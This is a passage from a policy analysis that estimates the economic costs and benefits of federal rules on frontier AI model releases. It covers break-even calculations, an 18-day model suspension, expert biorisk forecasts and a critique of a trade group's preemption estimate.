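Party control also matters. In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that programs were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress differed from what it was when they began. This is a reason to value the FRONTIER Act's equal number of Republican and Democratic sponsors, although the 1986 tax law shows that bipartisan support at the start is no guarantee.

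### The case for waiting

A bad release law might last too long, although the usual worry is that a law won't last. David Collingridge described a similar problem with technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Opponents of early legislation add that a law can become just as hard to change.

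The 1986 law on electronic privacy shows how a statute can fall behind technology. It let investigators obtain many emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because Congress wrote it when people seldom stored old messages online. In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution required a warrant anyway. The House voted 419 to 0 to change the statute in 2016, but the Senate never passed the bill.

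In September 2024, the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its ability to computing for longer when it answered. If he had signed the bill, California would have had a new law that measured training compute just as that became a worse guide to what models could do. A federal version with broad preemption would be worse in this respect, because no state could try something better while Congress debated a correction.

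Mistakes can still spread while Congress waits. Three states copied the 10^26 threshold from a revoked executive order into their laws without any decision by Congress. Some parts of a law also go out of date faster than others. Whatever the next generation of models looks like, developers will need written reasons, a deadline and a judge, and officials will need an explicit power to act in an emergency. The case for waiting is much stronger for required tests with fixed passing scores, because nobody yet knows how to set those scores.

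## How to estimate the cost of having no framework

While lawmakers wait for better evidence, officials have to deal with dangerous releases without a statute written for them. To estimate the cost of waiting, an analyst has to compare what happens now with what would happen under a particular law. Some parts of the comparison are fairly simple, such as the value lost during a shutdown. The harm that dangerous models might do probably matters most, but it is much harder to estimate.

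### Comparing two regimes

Any arrangement for releasing models, including the present one, has four kinds of cost each year:

- *D* is the delay cost, the benefit lost because models reach their users late.
- *H* is the expected harm from unsafe releases and from the spread of dangerous capabilities.
- *U* is the cost of uncertainty and conflicting rules, as when a company puts off an investment because it can't tell whether officials will let it launch.
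- *A* is the cost of administration and compliance, for the government and the companies together.

If 0 stands for the present arrangement and 1 for a specified statute, then

Cost of no framework = (D0 + H0 + U0 + A0) − (D1 + H1 + U1 + A1).

A positive result means the country loses by not having the statute, and a negative one means the statute would cost more than it saved.

The invented figures below, in billions of dollars a year, compare the present arrangement with two possible statutes. The first contains only an emergency power for officials, audits and reports. The second adds a 45-day wait before every major release.

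| | No framework | Emergency power | 45-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (D) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Expected harm (H) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Administration and compliance (A) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Cost of having no such statute | | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The country would gain $300 million a year from the emergency power and lose $1 billion a year from the 45-day wait, even though the wait prevents more harm. If the wait cut expected harm to $2 billion instead of $4 billion, it would become the best of the three options. The cost of having no framework therefore depends on which framework Congress would otherwise pass.

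The first column also has to describe the present arrangement accurately. The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 belongs in D0, but delays that companies choose for themselves, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, appear in every column and cancel out. Each cost should appear only once, so a lawyer's bill for comparing three states' rules could go under U or A, but not both.

### The 18-day suspension

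The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the easiest case to put into numbers, because its length is known. The other inputs here are assumptions. Suppose that Anthropic's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, that 30 percent of it would have come from the suspended models, and that customers could replace all but 20 percent of the value by using other models. The loss is then

$50 billion × 18/365 × 30% × 20% ≈ $148 million,

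or about $8.2 million a day. The 30 percent is especially uncertain because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order arrived.

Not all of the $148 million is a cost of having no statute. If a statute would have resolved the matter in seven days, customers would have lost the models for a week anyway. Only the other 11 days, worth about $90 million, would be due to the missing law. The result changes with the length of the shutdown under the statute:

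| Shutdown under the statute | Loss due to having no statute |
|---|---|
| None | $148 million |
| 7 days | $90 million |
| 18 days | $0 |
| 31 days | −$107 million |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility under the FRONTIER Act, whose deadline for a decision after a hearing could have fallen on July 13. The commerce secretary might also have decided sooner, or found that the facts did not meet the bill's standard for an order. An analyst would have to give each outcome a probability and take the weighted average.

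The other assumptions matter just as much. The next table changes them one at a time, and then all together, for the full 18 days:

| Assumption | Low value | Loss | High value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $25 billion | $74 million | $100 billion | $296 million |
| Share from the suspended models | 10% | $49 million | 50% | $247 million |
| Value that other models can't replace | 5% | $37 million | 50% | $370 million |
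| All three together | | $6 million | | $1.2 billion |

The highest result is 200 times the lowest. Anthropic could settle the first two assumptions from its own accounts. The third would take research on what customers did during the shutdown, and probably varies a lot from one customer to another. A programmer who switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 may have lost little, while a security team that relied on Mythos 5 may have had nothing comparable to switch to.

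### Why revenue is the wrong measure

The calculation starts from revenue because companies record it, but revenue measures neither what users gain from a model nor what society loses without it. Suppose a design firm pays $100 for a month of Fable 5 and would have been willing to pay $500, so it gains $400. When the model goes offline, the firm pays a competitor $100 for a model worth $450 to it, so its gain falls by $50. Anthropic loses $100 in revenue, and the competitor gains $100. If both models cost the same to run, society loses $50, half of Anthropic's lost revenue.

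Without a substitute, lost revenue understates the cost to society. If running the model for that firm costs Anthropic $40, the shutdown costs society $460, more than four times the lost revenue.

Surveys suggest that consumers can gain much more from generative AI than they pay for it. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson described asking Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that consumers had gained about $97 billion in 2024, many times what they paid. But losing all generative AI is much worse than losing one company's newest models for 18 days, so that ratio doesn't apply to the suspension.

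Some work was only postponed. A team that saved a job for July lost a few weeks, which may have made almost no difference or may have lost it a contract. The shutdown also harmed people who had never been Anthropic's customers, such as the users of software that a Mythos 5 partner would have repaired in June. H0 should include that harm and subtract any harm that the shutdown prevented, although Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers could have done the same things with other models.

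The $148 million is therefore a guide to the scale of the direct loss, which in this case is probably millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of that size could justify better procedures for emergency orders. But it is small compared with the possible harm from a dangerous release, so it isn't enough to settle whether Congress should give officials more or less power.

### How much danger a statute has to remove

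Nobody can calculate H0 and H1 with much confidence. Break-even analysis avoids the problem by asking how much harm a statute would have to prevent to be worth its other costs. For a single kind of disaster,

required cut in yearly probability = extra yearly cost ÷ harm from the disaster.

If a law costs $2 billion a year more than the present arrangement, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would do $100 billion in harm, the law must cut the yearly probability of that disaster by at least 2 percentage points to justify that cost. A member of Congress who thinks the law can't achieve that should vote against it, unless it also prevents other harm.

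A long wait could easily cost $2 billion. Suppose developers make four major releases a year, and each gives users $4 billion a year more in benefits than the models they already have. Holding each one for 45 days costs 4 × $4 billion × 45/365, or about $2 billion. A statute without a waiting period might cost only $200 million more than the present arrangement, mostly for audits and staff. The required cut in probability, in percentage points, is:

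| Extra yearly cost | $10 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| $2 billion | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

For comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, caused more than $10 billion in damage. A law with a 45-day wait would be hard to justify if its only benefit were preventing attacks on that scale.

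A law can cut the annual risk of disaster by 2 percentage points only if the risk without it is at least 2 percent. If that risk is 5 percent, the law would have to prevent two disasters in five. Over ten years, this reduction would lower the chance of at least one disaster from about 40 percent to 26 percent.

A law can also break even by making disasters smaller. If the risk stayed at 5 percent but a quick shutdown of a hosted model cut the damage from $100 billion to $60 billion, the saving would be 5 percent of $40 billion, again $2 billion a year. This is a reason to count the value of an emergency power separately from the value of a review before release.

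Breaking the probability of a disaster into steps helps because people may disagree about only one of them. Suppose in a given year there is a 50 percent chance that a developer finishes a model capable of causing a $100 billion disaster. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it releases the model without adequate safeguards, and that such a release has a 20 percent chance of leading to the disaster. Multiplying the three gives a 5 percent chance of the disaster from a model finished that year.

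Suppose further that a 45-day review would stop half of those releases, but that in 60 percent of the cases it stopped, attackers would get a comparable model elsewhere. Stopping a release would then help in only 40 percent of cases. The review would prevent 5% × 50% × 40%, or 1 percentage point, which is half of what it needs to break even. Even a review that caught every dangerous release would only break even. On these assumptions, better tests alone would not justify the wait by a clear margin. Supporters would also have to show that attackers could not soon get the same capability from an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months.

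### Evidence about rare disasters

The record of past disasters is of little use for estimating these probabilities. Even if no AI model has contributed to a $100 billion disaster in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, we can rule out only a yearly chance above about 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Models were also much weaker for most of that period.

Expert forecasts are the main alternative. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly risk that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers protected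 their models and the government required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

These forecasts are close to what a break-even analysis needs, because the specialists estimated the risk with and without safeguards. Federal agencies have recently valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 100,000 deaths would count as about $1.3 trillion. A statute costing $2 billion would break even if it reduced the yearly risk by about 0.15 percentage points, and the specialists expected the two safeguards together to reduce it by 1.1. But release bills don't require DNA screening, and the specialists did not attribute the whole reduction to protecting the models. They were also forecasting an event with almost no precedent. Most of them expected the virology milestone after 2030, but a separate test suggested that a model had already reached it by April 2025.

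Experts also disagree with other good forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, the same institute asked about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert said 12 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, said about 2 percent. Their views hardly converged after months of exchanging arguments.

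Given this disagreement, an analyst should publish the break-even figure beside a range of forecasts. If every serious forecast is above the break-even point, the law is worth passing. That seems possible for the emergency power, which breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. For a 45-day wait, the answer depends much more on whose forecast Congress believes.

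### Uncertainty and investment

A company that can't undo an investment has a reason to wait until the rules are clear. Baker, Bloom and Davis, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), measured this uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and government policy. They found that an increase in this measure as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by a fall of about 6 percent in American investment. Bad economic news could cause both the articles and the fall, and their statistical controls can't fully exclude that.

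Elections provide a cleaner test because their dates are often fixed in advance. Julio and Yook's *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) compared companies in 48 countries and found that investment was, on average, 4.8 percent lower in national election years than in other years.

Trade with China offers a closer parallel to the export-control threat. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Congress could have ended China's normal tariff treatment in any year, which would have raised tariffs sharply. Congress never did, and the tariffs Chinese exporters paid changed very little when China joined. But *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) attributes more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005 to the removal of the threat. A power that officials rarely use can therefore still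 be expensive. After June 2026, a developer planning a launch similarly had to consider that the Commerce Department might send another letter.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to AI developers, which are racing each other and may invest whatever the rules are. The cost of postponing an investment is the return lost during the delay, not the full amount postponed. If uncertainty leads companies to delay $1 billion of investment that would have earned 10 percent a year, a one-year delay costs about $100 million.

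A new statute would not reduce U to zero and might raise it at first. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would have to wait for the under secretary's rules on frameworks and independent verification organizations, and for courts to decide which state duties survived. The savings would come later, if the rules were clear and stayed in place.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The technology trade group CCIA gives a much larger estimate of the cost of conflicting rules. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save $39 billion through cheaper federal contracts and raise an additional $561 billion in tax receipts from 2026 through 2035.

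CCIA's estimate of a $39 billion saving starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on professional services over ten years. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive. It then assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent, and multiplies the two percentages to get a saving of 3 percent. That calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and that number rises by a fifth, only eight more start. The saving would then be 1.2 percent, or about $16 billion. CCIA also assumes that competition would make contractors pass all of the saving on to the government.

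The tax estimate has a more serious problem. CCIA takes its growth figure from Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates how much of the economy's work AI could do, how much of that work would be worth automating, and how much money automating it would save. It projects that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

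CCIA treats that entire 1.5 percent as the effect of preemption. Its table compares the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast with a column labeled GDP under federal preemption, and the 2035 gap is $659 billion, exactly 1.5 percent. The government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP in taxes, and applying that share to each year's gap gives $561 billion in revenue over the decade. The calculation is right only if, without preemption, state laws would eliminate everything AI would have added to the economy by 2035. But CCIA argues only that state laws would slow adoption and push most of the gains beyond the ten-year period.

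CCIA doesn't estimate what share of AI's benefits state laws would prevent. If the share were 10 percent, the same method would produce $56 billion in tax receipts, and if it were 1 percent, $5.6 billion. Arnon, CCIA's source, found in an analysis he called "very preliminary" that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA's estimate of the tax receipts from preemption alone is higher than that, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because deficits depend on spending as well as taxes.

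CCIA also spreads the growth evenly, at about 0.15 percentage points a year from 2026. Arnon expected it to start more slowly, at 0.09 points in 2027, and peak at about 0.2 points in 2032, so CCIA counts some of the tax receipts too early.

Six months earlier, the same economist had estimated a total of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He assumed there that AI would raise growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, but counted a flat $120 billion of extra output every year. In the later paper, he used a much lower growth rate but let the gains build up from year to year. That change in method more than doubled the estimated tax receipts and raised the total.

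CCIA used the lowest of the four economic forecasts it considered, Arnon's, and gives plausible reasons why inconsistent rules could slow adoption. But its estimate covers every kind of state AI law and leaves out any harm those laws prevent. Tax receipts are also a poor measure of U, since a tax moves money from companies and workers to the government. The loss to society is the output that never gets produced. For a law about frontier releases, U is probably a tiny fraction of $600 billion, because the law would displace only a few state duties on a few large companies.

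### What federal guidance requires

Circular A-4, issued by the White House budget office (OMB), is federal agencies' standard guide to weighing the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 original, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. OMB had listed no later replacement by July 2026, so the 2003 version appears to be in force.

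That version supports the approach described here. Under it, agencies should compare a rule with the world without it, and consider alternatives. Where they can't put a value on an important benefit, they should do a break-even calculation. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they should formally analyze the probabilities.

The 2003 version also has agencies discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year, so preventing a $100 billion disaster ten years from now counts as $74 billion or $51 billion today. The 2023 version used 2 percent, which would give $82 billion. The 2003 version focuses on effects within the United States and has agencies report foreign effects separately, so the main total would leave out most of what a Canadian customer lost when Fable 5 went offline.

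The circular applies to regulations, so the Commerce Department could send its June letter without any such analysis. Congress doesn't have to follow it either. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget and identifies large costs the bill would impose on companies. It doesn't normally estimate the losses from a disaster that the bill might prevent, so a testing office would appear in its estimate mainly as an expense.

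Another order could make a statute slower to carry out. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). The order exempts rules connected with national security, and Commerce could argue that rules on frontier models qualify. If it lost that argument over audit standards, for example, it would have to find ten rules to remove before the audits could begin. An estimate of H1 should allow for such delays, because a law prevents little harm until officials carry it out.

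### The value of keeping options open

Comparing two fixed regimes can undervalue an early, limited law because it leaves out what the law would let the government do later. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the ability to regulate it well. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, definitions that officials can update, and the capacity to test models before release. Building that ability takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is clear may start too late.

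Suppose that a testing office with basic legal powers costs $200 million a year, and that there is a 10 percent chance that clear evidence of a serious danger appears after two years. Only a government with the office can respond in time to prevent $10 billion in harm. The office costs $400 million over the two years and prevents $1 billion in expected harm, for a net gain of $600 million. It is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 4 percent. A 45-day wait that began immediately would cost $2 billion a year, or $4 billion over the two years, to prevent the same harm.

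Preparation would lose much of this advantage if the danger arrived before the evidence, because only a rule already in force could help then. The example also assumes that officials would read the evidence correctly and act on it. CAISI's minor part in the June decision is a reason to doubt this.

Winter and Bullock go further and say that, if governments accept that transformative AI may be near, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" will be worth the cost. That claim is too strong, because a measure can improve the odds slightly and still cost more than it saves, which is why a break-even calculation is needed. They also expect their measures to burden companies only negligibly. This is reasonable for reporting channels, but a mandatory test could delay a release unless the law gave officials a short deadline. Officials could also misuse a power that was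 created as a precaution.

The idea of option value comes partly from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision, such as flooding a valley for a dam, has an extra cost because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, which is another reason for a law to require more evidence before a developer does it. But users never get back the time they spend waiting for a release, and the argument is weaker once a comparable model is public.

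Option value should not be added to the formula as a fifth cost. D and H already include it if the analyst compares the regimes over several years and assumes officials can change course as evidence arrives.

### Records that would improve the estimate

The government could improve the estimate of D most easily by logging every request to delay or limit a release. Each entry would list the planned and actual release dates, the official who made the request, the reason, and any changes to the model between those dates. If developers have agreed to undisclosed requests, D0 is larger than it appears. If most requests led to a useful repair, H0 is smaller than it would otherwise be. Officials could publish yearly totals and keep the details confidential while security required it.

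For suspensions, researchers need usage records from before, during and after the shutdown. These would show how many customers moved to an older model from the same company, went to a competitor, or stopped work. They would also show how quickly some customers came back, which would indicate how good the substitutes were. Comparing customers who had depended on Fable 5 with similar customers who had not could replace the assumed 20 percent with a measurement. Developers would not want competitors to see these records, so a federal statistical agency could hold them and publish only the results.

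Incident records should include near misses as well as disasters, because near misses are much more common. Estimating H requires records of which model was involved and whether its help made a difference, including whether the attacker could have used another public model. Records should also include when the developer found the problem and how long it took to stop it. California's first summary of reported incidents, expected from January 2027, could provide a start. A new law would make companies report more, so an increase in reports afterward would not show that models had become more dangerous.

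Published compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of business. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, writes that new privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost small businesses in California nearly $16,000 a year, but few of those businesses will train a frontier model. Congress could ask the largest developers what they spend on audits, reports and safety tests, and what they would have spent without the law. If a company already spends $30 million a year on tests and a statute raises that to $35 million, the statute adds $5 million to A. Developers have a reason to exaggerate the increase, so auditors should check their figures against spending data collected before Congress passes the law.
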